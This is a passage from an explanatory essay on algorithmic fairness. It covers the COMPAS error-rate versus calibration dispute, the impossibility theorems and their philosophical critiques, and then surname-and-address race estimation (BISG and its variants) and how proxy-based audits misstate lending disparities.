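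Commercial scoring is mostly lawful too. The Commission accepts credit scores based on relevant financial data, and it allows an insurer to raise a driver's premium proportionately if a device in his car shows that he speeds. This resembles the distinction between Jake's phone and Harry's eye. The rule is strictest where a prediction could label someone a criminal because of traits he shares with others, and looser where the evidence comes from his own conduct or the decision only sets a price.

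The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable six months later, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that regulators had not announced any action under it. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*. No court has yet decided the hardest question, which is how much evidence about the person it takes for a prediction no longer to rest "solely" on a profile.

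## Does matching each group's real rate make a risk score fair?

In Jeffrey Ewert's case, the Supreme Court of Canada told the prison service to find out whether its risk tools work for Indigenous prisoners. Even if the research had shown that Indigenous and other prisoners with the same score reoffend equally often, an Indigenous prisoner who never reoffends might still have been more likely to get a high score than a non-Indigenous prisoner who never reoffends. Researchers disagree about which of these comparisons matters for fairness. Their argument began with COMPAS, the tool that rated Eric Loomis high risk.

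### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS rates offenders using information about their criminal record, work, housing and personality, but not their race. In 2016 the news website ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. The tool was wrong about Black and white defendants about equally often, but in opposite directions. It had classed 44.9% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again as dangerous, compared with 23.5% of the white ones, according to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had not classed 28.0% of the Black ones and 47.7% of the white ones as dangerous.

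The first two figures are *false positive rates*, the share of people without the outcome whom a tool wrongly predicts to have it. The last two are *false negative rates*, the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. ProPublica argued that a fair tool would have equal error rates, meaning each of these rates is the same for every group.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, did not dispute the figures. It replied that the predictions were equally accurate for both races, and other researchers found that at each score about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. This is close to *calibration within groups*, which requires that in each group the people given a score of x have the outcome at rate x. It is not an exact match because COMPAS scores rank offenders and are not probabilities.

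### Why the two tests conflict

Suppose a tool labels some people high-risk in two groups of 1,000, and half of one group and 30% of the other will reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 60% | 60% |
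| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk if they belong to the group with the higher base rate of reoffending.

Bayes' rule explains the conflict. It multiplies a group's odds of reoffending by the label's likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders who get the label divided by the share of non-reoffenders who get it. Equal error rates make this ratio the same in both groups, so groups that start with different odds also end with different odds. The label in the table is equally reliable for both groups only because its likelihood ratio is 1.5 in one and 3.5 in the other. So when base rates differ, a tool that catches some reoffenders and raises some false alarms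 can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels. Alexandra Chouldechova published a theorem of this kind for yes-or-no predictions in 2017.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Their version of equal error rates compares averages. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not have the outcome, and y the average score of those who do. Both averages must be the same in every group. If the group's base rate is b, its average score is (1 − b)x + by, and so

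average score − b = x − b(x + 1 − y)

In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so the left side is 0 and b = x / (x + 1 − y). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same b. The only exception is when x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the tool gives a score of 0 to everyone who won't reoffend and 1 to everyone who will.

Few real cases have equal base rates or perfect predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. They do not recommend which condition to give up. The result applies to a judge's hunches as much as to software.

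### The labelled coins

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness does not require equal error rates. He considers eleven statistical tests of fairness and describes a perfectly fair algorithm that fails ten of them.

In the example with labelled coins and two rooms, people receive their coins and rooms at random. The algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins with each label land heads at exactly the labelled rate.

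In room A, the algorithm predicts heads for the 12 people with 0.75 coins, and 9 of them toss heads, as does 1 of the other 8. In room B, it predicts heads for the 10 people with 0.6 coins, and 6 of them toss heads, as do 4 of the other 10. In each room, 10 of the 20 people toss heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
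| Share of heads predictions that are right (positive predictive value) | 9/12 = 3/4 | 6/10 = 3/5 |
| Average score of people who toss heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who toss tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The rooms differ because most coins in room A are strongly biased, which makes them easier to predict. The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best available information, so it seems absurd to call it unfair to the people in room B. Hedden concludes that if the algorithm fails a test, fairness can't require passing that test. The algorithm always passes calibration, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of heads in either room.

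Equalising the error rates would make matters worse. The labels contain everything there is to know, so nobody can predict room B's coins as well as room A's. The algorithm would have to get more of room A's coins wrong on purpose, which would not help anyone in room B. *Designing equitable algorithms* similarly argues that, in real systems, popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

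Hedden thinks calibration is only "perhaps" a requirement for fairness, and he allows that failing one of the other tests can be evidence of unfairness. The random assignment in his example also limits what it shows about COMPAS. If thousands of people were assigned to two rooms at random, both rooms would have almost the same mix of coins and almost the same error rates. A gap like the one between 44.9% and 23.5% is very unlikely to arise by chance. It has causes, such as differences in people's criminal records, and some of these may be unjust.

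### What can a system achieve if it can't see the room?

When the coins are labelled, the algorithm can be calibrated for each room without using the room as an input. When they are unlabelled, and the chance of heads is 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, it has to use the room to be calibrated, and Hedden would let it do so.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each room and the system can't tell who is in which room. The best it can do is give everyone 0.2. This predicts the right total, 400 heads, but the score is twice the real rate in room A and two thirds of the real rate in room B. It passes the test of equal error rates, since people who toss heads have an average score of 0.2 in both rooms, and so do people who toss tails. Scoring people by room is calibrated but fails that test, because people who toss heads then average 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B.

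Now suppose 300 people in room A and 700 in room B wear badges, which the system can see. Of these 1,000 people, 30 in room A and 210 in room B will toss heads, so the system gives them all 0.24. People without badges, 70% of whom are in room A, get 0.16. Each score matches the overall rate among the people who receive it, but not their rate within either room. The average score is 0.184 in room A and 0.216 in room B, a gap of about 3 percentage points, while the real rates are 20 points apart. People who toss heads also have different average scores in the two rooms, so the system now fails both tests.

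A better clue brings the scores closer to calibration. If 10 people in room A and 990 in room B wear the badge, the average scores for the two rooms are 10.4% and 29.6%. But the badge then reveals the room almost perfectly, so a system that uses it is hardly blind to the room. In general, a mixed rate can't be calibrated within groups if their base rates differ and the evidence leaves membership uncertain, because everyone with the same evidence gets the same score even though the outcome rate among them differs by group.

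This holds only if knowing a person's group still helps predict the outcome once the system has used its other information. In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues use, people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, so a system can be calibrated without seeing the group. They point out that a well-calibrated tool's output comes close to this pattern, which is how COMPAS could be roughly calibrated by race without asking about it.

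### Predictions made from other people's records

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept Hedden's verdict on the coins but deny that it settles anything about COMPAS. You can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times. A court can't estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending by releasing him over and over, so the makers of COMPAS used other defendants' records.

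Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. Suppose a car insurer can set a driver's premium with a model trained only on her own driving, or with one trained on many other people of her age and sex. The second model makes her pay for what others did. Viganò and colleagues argue that this fails to treat her as an individual, which is wrong unless something else justifies it. A tool like COMPAS then needs a justification, and part of it might be that its mistakes harm different groups proportionately, which equal error rates could ensure. They claim only that the coin example doesn't rule out a fairness requirement of equal error rates, not that they have shown there is one.

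Hedden's paper contains a second example that is harder for Viganò and colleagues to answer. People scored by any well-calibrated tool for predicting reoffending, built from other people's records, are sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody would call the tool unfair to people because of their room. So using other people's records is not enough to require equal error rates. Viganò and colleagues could reply that the requirement covers only groups such as races, because of how society has treated them. But then that history is the reason for the requirement, which would apply even to a tool that used only a person's own record.

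### Base rate tracking

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a different test. *Base rate tracking* requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, so the scores must not exaggerate or shrink a real difference. For example, if women reoffended much less often than men, a tool that predicted similar rates for both would be unfair to women. The blind system with the badges fails this test because it shrinks a gap of 20 points to about 3.

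Not everyone shares the intuition behind the second half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. For example, airports scan every passenger's bags, although some passengers are less likely than others to be carrying something forbidden.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that every calibrated score passes Eva's test, but a score can pass without being calibrated. In their example, two of three Asian people and one of three Hispanic people have some trait. A tool gives each Asian person a score of 5/6 and each Hispanic person 1/2. Both scores are 1/6 too high, so they aren't calibrated, but they pass the test because the difference between them matches the difference between the groups' real rates.

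Base rate tracking is therefore easier to satisfy than calibration, but it still conflicts with equal error rates. The formula for Kleinberg's result shows why. Eva's test requires "average score − b" to be the same in both groups, although it need not be 0. If x and y are also the same, this is possible only if b is the same or the predictions are perfect. Eva also considers comparing ratios instead of differences. Stewart and colleagues state that the same result holds for ratios, but it needs one more exception. A tool that gives 0 to everyone without the trait and 0.5 to everyone with it passes both the ratio test and the test of equal error rates, whatever the base rates. Changing every 0.5 to 1 would make that tool perfect.

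Eva's test looks only at averages, which is its weakness. In one of Eva's examples, which Hu criticises, a tool scores drivers only by their credit rating. The four groups are the same size.

| Driver | Real risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers both have a real average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so the tool passes. Eva concludes that it is fair to both age groups because its errors cancel out. Hu replies that this doesn't help an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young one. The tool also gives young drivers with bad credit twice the score of those with good credit, although credit makes no difference to their risk. Hu is right that this looks unfair, and checking calibration within age groups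 would have revealed it.

### A hiring panel with equal error rates

Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration either. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for jobs. Past discrimination kept women from gaining the experience the work needs, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring panel judges applications correctly 90% of the time, whether they come from men or women. It approves 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, and 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women.

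The panel's error rates are 10% for both sexes, but an approved man has an 84% chance (162/194) of being qualified and an approved woman only a 27% chance (18/66). Researchers often test employers for bias by sending identical applications under men's and women's names. Such a test would show no bias here, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is none. The panel could narrow the gap between the two chances by giving every man extra points, but it would be odd to call the panel biased against men for not doing so.

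If a lack of calibration isn't unfair in hiring, it is hard to see why it should be unfair in sentencing. Lippert-Rasmussen considers and rejects several possible reasons, such as that courts punish people while employers benefit them, or that a court acts for the state. He tentatively concludes that a lack of calibration is unfair only if it does not result from different base rates. That would, in principle, allow a court to correct unequal error rates.

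The philosopher Robert Long had defended COMPAS by arguing that a Black defendant whom the tool wrongly rated dangerous would have got the same score if he had been white and everything else in his file had been the same. So the higher false positive rate for Black defendants gives him no reason to wish he were white. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that an unqualified man can't complain about the hiring panel either, since he would have had the same 10% chance of approval if he had been an unqualified woman.

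Both arguments rely on the idea that identical files should get identical treatment, which probably explains people's reactions to the two cases. To make its approvals calibrated, the panel would have to judge a woman's application more harshly than the same application from a man. To equalise the error rates, a court would have to treat a Black defendant more leniently than a white one with the same score. People who dislike both changes are defending blindness to groups, not calibration or equal error rates. But blindness has a drawback too. When the coins had no labels, everyone in room A got twice the score their coins justified.

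### Error rates as a warning sign

The law professor Deborah Hellman treats unequal errors as possible evidence of unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. She compares each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives. Whoever sets a cut-off decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss, so different ratios may mean that they made this trade-off differently for different groups. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate is about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants. The tool seems to err on the side of caution with Black defendants and leniency with white ones.

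This evidence can mislead. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cut-off of 0.5 for everyone. A difference in ratios is a good reason to examine how a tool works, but it doesn't show that anyone cared less about one group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that fits the examples better. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonable loss elsewhere. The coin predictions pass this test because nobody can improve them for room B. The Canadian prison service probably failed it, since for years it did not investigate whether its tools worked less well for Indigenous prisoners.

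### Scores for people who belong to many groups

Hu disputes a common defense of calibration, which is that a score then "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu argues that it doesn't, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose everyone in the table below scores 8 out of 10, a score meant to indicate an 80% risk. The table gives the share of each group who have the outcome, and the groups are the same size.

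| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The rate is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, since the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, belongs to groups with rates of 80%, 67.5% and 70%. A judge who knows the tool is calibrated by race still doesn't know which of these rates applies to her, which is the reference class problem again.

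Testing more groups doesn't remove the difficulty. Only a perfect tool is calibrated for every group, because any tool that makes mistakes is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people who scored 8 and did not have the outcome. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, shows that allowing a margin of error hardly helps. If a score is within 5 percentage points of the real rate in every possible group, it must be at least 95% for each person who has the outcome and at most 5% for each person without it.

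A defender could answer that calibration guarantees accurate scores on average for a group, not an accurate score for Emily. Hu thinks this guarantee is worth much less, since it is little comfort to a badly scored woman that scores for white people are right on average. Hu adds that if a judge knew which group's rate was right for each defendant, he could look it up and would not need calibration to reassure him.

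Hu is right that calibration for a few groups doesn't show that a person's score is right, but failures of calibration are still informative. In Hu's example, checking the scores by sex shows that women with a score of 8 are on average 12.5 points less likely to have the outcome than their score indicates. Emily could use that to challenge her score. Hu leaves open that calibration may be useful for diagnosis in this way. Methods such as multicalibration extend the check to many groups.

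### What calibration still offers

Calibration also affects how people use a score. A judge who knows that an 8 means 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women has a reason to read it differently depending on the defendant's sex. Kleinberg and colleagues consider removing that reason one of the main advantages of calibration.

A calibrated score can still ignore everything about a person except their group. Stewart points out that a tool can give everyone the base rate of their group. If 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, everyone in the first gets a score of 50% and everyone in the second gets 30%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but someone in the first group who never reoffends gets a higher score than someone in the second who does. A person with an exemplary record would have a strong complaint that the tool ignores relevant information about them.

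The accuracy of a calibrated score also depends on the records used to calibrate it. ProPublica and COMPAS's defenders both had to use new arrests or charges as a stand-in for new crimes. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool calibrated to these records would rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate, and comparing its scores with arrests would not reveal the error.

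Even a well-calibrated score based on good records doesn't guarantee a fair decision. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue that unfairness comes from how people use a prediction in a particular context, not from the prediction model itself. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

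Hedden uses the same distinction to argue for keeping an accurate risk tool and changing the bail rules, the cut-offs or the social conditions that make one group riskier. He compares the tool with a charge for driving into a city at rush hour, which falls hardest on poorer drivers. He would keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, because two goals are easier to reach with two measures. But a company that sells risk tools can't rewrite bail law, and legislators may refuse to. In such cases, Hedden accepts that modifying the tool or giving it up may be the best remedy available, even if the tool is fair.

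## How is a person's group estimated when nobody recorded it?

ProPublica could compare COMPAS's errors by race only because it knew each defendant's race. US car lenders usually can't check their own decisions this way, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*) bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, where lenders have to ask. Lenders may also ask to test their own compliance, but they must tell applicants that they don't have to answer.

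The ban makes it harder for a lender to use race against an applicant, but it also hides the information needed to check whether the lender treats races alike. Congress ordered lenders to collect such data on small businesses too. Collection will start on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The final rule covers fewer loans and lenders than an earlier version, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accepted that this may leave less data for enforcing fair-lending law, as GAO's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reports.

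Other organisations never collected the information. Only six states, all in the South, have voter files that include self-reported race. Cannon and Rosenman (2026) therefore had to estimate the race of California's voters when they studied who elects the Los Angeles City Council in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*. They concluded that 43% of the voters who chose the current council were white, compared with 29% of the city's population.

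### Combining a surname with an address

Cannon and Rosenman used a version of *BISG*, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers first developed to study disparities in health care. The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) describes how the bureau uses it to examine lenders. The surname and address are a *proxy*, recorded information used in place of an unrecorded trait.

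The Census Bureau publishes the racial mix of people with each common surname. In 2010, more than 98% of people named Xiong were Asian, more than 87% of those named Washington were Black and almost 98% of those named Yoder were white (Census Bureau, *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity*, 2017). Other surnames are much less informative. Lee, for example, is common among Asian Americans, but most Florida voters with that name are white or Black (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, *ℓBISG*, 2026).

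BISG then asks what share of each race's national population lives in the person's district. If r is a race, s a surname and g a district, the formula is

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

where ∝ means "proportional to". One works out the product for each race, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 45% of people with a certain surname are Black and 55% are white. Someone with that surname lives in a district that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents.

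Black: 0.45 × 0.0003 = 0.000135

White: 0.55 × 0.0001 = 0.000055

The address has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds that the person is Black rather than white from 45:55 to 135:55. The probability that the person is Black is therefore 135/190, or about 71%, and the probability that they are white is about 29%.

Living in this district makes it more likely that someone is Black, even though most residents are white, because Black people are a much larger share of the district than of the country. In 2020 about 12% of Americans were Black and 58% were white, so the district has roughly 12,000 Black and 19,000 white residents. Multiplying the surname figures by the district's own mix, 39% to 61%, would give 34% Black, which is too low because the surname figures already reflect the larger size of the white population and this would count it twice.

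### When surname and address are not independent

Bayes' rule requires P(g | r, s), the chance that someone of that race *and that surname* lives in the district. The Census Bureau does not publish this figure, so BISG uses P(g | r) instead. The substitution is correct only if, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that people often live near relatives who share their name. Suppose that a large white family with the surname in the example has lived in the district for generations, so that 0.05% of all white people with that name live there instead of 0.01%. The odds become 0.45 × 0.03 to 0.55 × 0.05, and the probability that the person is Black falls to 33%, but BISG would still give 71%.

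The assumption also fails where a broad category contains several ethnic groups. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and tend to settle in different places, and so do Americans of Mexican and Cuban origin. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction, proposed by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, that uses voter files to measure how often each surname occurs in each place.

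The failures may be small on average. Chasalow and colleagues converted names from Florida and North Carolina to numbers and found that differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names within a racial group, beyond what chance would produce. But comparing counties would largely miss relatives who live on the same street.

### First names and rare surnames

An extension called BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each race's product by P(f | r), the share of people of that race whose first name is f. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds in the example that the person is Black rise from 135:55 to 270:55, a probability of about 83%. BIFSG also assumes that first names and surnames are independent within a race and place, which is doubtful for Asian Americans because each ethnic group has its own typical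 pairings.

Until recently, researchers had no national table of first names by race. The Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) announced one in April, along with new surname tables. The tables list about 53,600 first names and 156,600 surnames, each held by at least 100 people. Newsday reports that the census recorded 7.8 million different surnames, so the tables include about 2% of them. Still, 90% of the population has one of the listed surnames.

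For the other 10%, BISG normally uses the country's overall racial mix in place of surname figures. The national mix then cancels out of the formula, leaving only the district's racial mix, so neighbours with rare Polish and rare Vietnamese surnames get identical probabilities. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that Hispanic people made up about 31% of the voters with unlisted surnames but only 10% of those with listed ones.

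Dasanaike and Imai estimate the racial mix of unlisted surnames using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They trained a neural network to predict the racial mix of listed surnames from their embeddings, then applied it to the unlisted ones. A rare surname that resembles common Hispanic ones therefore gets a high probability of being Hispanic. A second network, trained on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states, also accounts for how first, middle and last names combine.

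They tested both networks on voters in North Carolina and Florida. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG's estimates of the Hispanic share in each neighbourhood were off by 12.2 percentage points on average. The surname network cut this error to 9.6 points, and the full-name network cut it to 3.0. Across all voters, including the large majority with listed surnames, the error fell only from 4.5 points to 4.0.

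### Using lists instead of tables

Few countries publish tables of surnames by ethnic group, and the US tables don't separate groups such as Chinese and Korean Americans. Chasalow and colleagues' method, ℓBISG, needs only a list of typical names for each group and data on where the groups live. To make the lists, they had a language model write up to 1,000 surnames for each of four racial groups.

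A network scores every surname by how closely it resembles the names on each group's list. The scores aren't probabilities, since Lee resembles the names on the Asian list even if few of Florida's Lees are Asian. The method uses the scores only to sort similar surnames into clusters. It then estimates from geography how common each cluster is in each group.

Suppose that 80% of the people in one town belong to group A and the rest to group B, while in a second town 20% belong to A. Surnames from a certain cluster belong to 33% of people in the first town and 12% in the second. If x is the share of group A with such a name, and y the share of group B, then

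0.8x + 0.2y = 0.33

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.12

We can find the solution, x = 0.40 and y = 0.05, without knowing any individual's group. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the second town with one of these surnames belongs to A are 0.2 × 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.05, or 2 to 1.

This method assumes only that the share of each group whose names fall in a given cluster is the same everywhere, a weaker assumption than BISG's. If Mexican and Cuban surnames fall in the same cluster, it doesn't matter that one county has more Mexican surnames and another has more Cuban ones.

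In tests on voters who had reported their race, ℓBISG nearly matched standard BISG for white voters in both Florida and North Carolina and for Hispanic voters in Florida. It did worse for Black and Asian voters because its lists were less distinctive. Only 17% of the Floridians with a surname on the language model's Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list drawn from the Census tables. The results may slightly overstate the method's performance, since the language model could have seen older Census surname tables in its training data.

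ℓBISG can even estimate where the groups live, but only if hardly anyone outside a group has a name on its list. When Chasalow and colleagues used 1900 census records to separate Chinese from Japanese residents, only 19% of the people with a surname on the Chinese list were Chinese.

### How often the estimates are right

Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and gave each one the most probable label. This is a form of *hard assignment*, which places a person in a single group and discards the probability. The table is calculated from their counts.

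| Group | Members who got the right label | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

About 81% of the labels were correct, compared with 67% if everyone had been labelled white. The method labelled nearly a third of Black voters white, but only 7% of white voters Black.

Finer location data probably helps. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used BIFSG with the racial mix of registered voters on each person's census block, whereas Xin and colleagues had used ZIP code areas. Across the six states that record race, the method correctly identified about 77% of Black voters.

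Keeping the probabilities gives better totals than hard assignment. In Florida, Chasalow and colleagues found that giving everyone their likeliest race under standard BISG overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 points. Someone who is 60% likely to be white counts as a whole white voter. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the white share by only 1.4 points. (Errors in comparisons *between* groups are a separate problem.)

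The probabilities are also reasonably well calibrated. For Black voters, predicted and actual shares differed by an average of about 2 percentage points or less in Florida and about 3 in North Carolina, with both BISG and ℓBISG. Calibration was noticeably worse for Hispanic and Asian voters.

### Women with a husband's surname

Dasanaike found that BIFSG correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. Among Hispanic voters, it was correct for 85.8% of men and 79.0% of women. Much of the difference comes from women who took the surname of a husband of another race, since BIFSG then uses his surname to estimate her race.

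The clearest evidence comes from North Carolina, whose old voter files show the surnames women had before they changed them. Dasanaike looked at women who lived with a man of another race and shared his surname. BIFSG correctly identified 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women from their current surnames, compared with 50.6% and 40.1% from their earlier ones. Women in such couples make up about 13% of Asian women in the six states, and leaving them out roughly halves the gap between Asian men and women.

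Some of these errors are avoidable. In parts of the South, many married women use their maiden name as a middle name, and using that name instead of the married surname reduces the errors. Ignoring the surnames of all married women improves the estimates for those who married someone of another race but worsens them for the many who didn't.

In Lebanon, ℓBISG estimates a voter's religious sect from their name and locality. The locality causes errors for married women, who keep their surnames but vote where their husband's family is registered. ℓBISG was right for 88.6% of women registered under their own sect but only 29.4% of those registered under another. For the second group, using the name alone was right for 52%.

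### Why a calibrated probability can be wrong about most people

Suppose 1,000 people are each 40% likely to be Black, 35% likely to be white and 25% likely to be Hispanic, based on their names and addresses. If these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, 400 of them are Black, 350 are white and 250 are Hispanic. "Black" is the best single guess for each person, but it is wrong for 600 of them. Similarly, four out of five of the North Carolina voters whose most likely group was "other" belonged to a different category in the table.

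A high probability can also be badly wrong for a subgroup that further information would identify. Suppose 1,000 women each have a 90% probability of being white, based on their surnames and addresses, and 900 of them are white. Sixty of the women have a Hispanic maiden name on record, and 50 of those 60 are Hispanic. The 90% figure is right for the 1,000 women together but far too high for those 60. This is the reference class problem again, because BISG is at best calibrated for people who share a surname and a district, taken as a group.

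Dasanaike and Imai describe calibration as a property of aggregates. They therefore give less weight to calibration among voters with unlisted surnames, since few researchers would study those voters separately. That makes sense for estimating the make-up of an electorate, but it is little help for a question about one loan applicant whose surname isn't in the table.

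## Can unfair treatment be measured when groups are only estimated?

Regulators usually want to know whether Black loan applicants as a whole do worse than white ones, and rarely need to know the race of any one applicant. Averaging people's probabilities of belonging to each group estimates the groups' sizes fairly well. Comparing how the groups fare is harder, because errors about who belongs to which group are often correlated with the outcome being studied.

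### Two ways to estimate a gap

After hard assignment, an auditor can compare the groups' average outcomes as if the labels were true. People whose membership probability passes the cut-off for no group drop out of the comparison. The alternative is to weight, so that everyone counts towards every group in proportion to their membership probability. The weighted approval rate for group a is

Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

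where pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group a, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved that person's loan and 0 if not.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) use two imaginary lenders to show how wrong these estimates can be. Each lender has 200 applicants from two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has 30 from a and 70 from b. Someone who knows only an applicant's neighbourhood would estimate a 70% chance that an applicant from the rich neighbourhood belongs to group a, and a 30% chance for one from the poor neighbourhood. The third lender in the table is a variation on their second.

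| | Lender 1: only income counts | Lender 2: favours b among neighbours | Lender 3: favours a among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area, approvals for a / b | 100% / 100% | 70% / 80% | 80% / 70% |
| Poor area, approvals for a / b | 0% / 0% | 20% / 30% | 30% / 20% |
| True gap between a and b | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Gap by hard assignment | 100 points | 46 points | 54 points |
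| Gap by weighting | 40 points | 18.4 points | 21.6 points |

The first lender approves 70 of the 100 people in group a and 30 of the 100 in group b, a gap of 40 points. Hard assignment with a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the rich area as a and everyone in the poor area as b, so it finds approval rates of 100% and 0%. It counts 30 approved members of group b as members of a, and 30 rejected members of a as members of b. Weighting gives group a 0.7 of each approval in the rich area, or 70 approvals for 100 people, which is the correct rate.

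The second lender approves 73 people in the rich area and 27 in the poor one. Hard assignment therefore gives a gap of 46 points. Weighting gives group a 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2 approvals and group b the other 40.8, a gap of 18.4 points. The true figures are 55 and 45, a gap of 10 points, so both methods exaggerate the gap, though weighting does so much less.

### Where the weighted estimate goes wrong

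Consider everyone who shares the same value z of the proxy, such as a neighbourhood. Let A be 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 for an approval, and let p(z) be the share of these people who belong to a. By the definition of covariance,

E[AY | z] = p(z) × E[Y | z] + Cov(A, Y | z)

The left side is the share of these people who belong to group a and get a loan. Weighting captures only the first term on the right, because it has to treat everyone with the same proxy alike. Averaging over all values of z and dividing by P(a), the group's share of all applicants, gives

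weighted rate for a − true rate for a = −E[Cov(A, Y | z)] / P(a)

The rate for group b is off in the opposite direction, by the same covariance divided by P(b). When a and b are the only groups, the two errors add up to

weighted gap − true gap = −E[Cov(A, Y | z)] / (P(a) × P(b))

Within a neighbourhood, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' approval rates there. For the second lender, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 and changing the sign gives 0.084, or 8.4 points, which is the difference between 18.4 and 10.

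Weighting is exact if people with the same proxy fare equally well on average whatever their group. This would hold for an algorithm that decides only on information the proxy already contains. If a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race, the condition fails and the estimate misses part of the discrimination, as it does with the third lender. Weighting is therefore most likely to underestimate discrimination when it is this direct, which is the case that should worry an auditor most.

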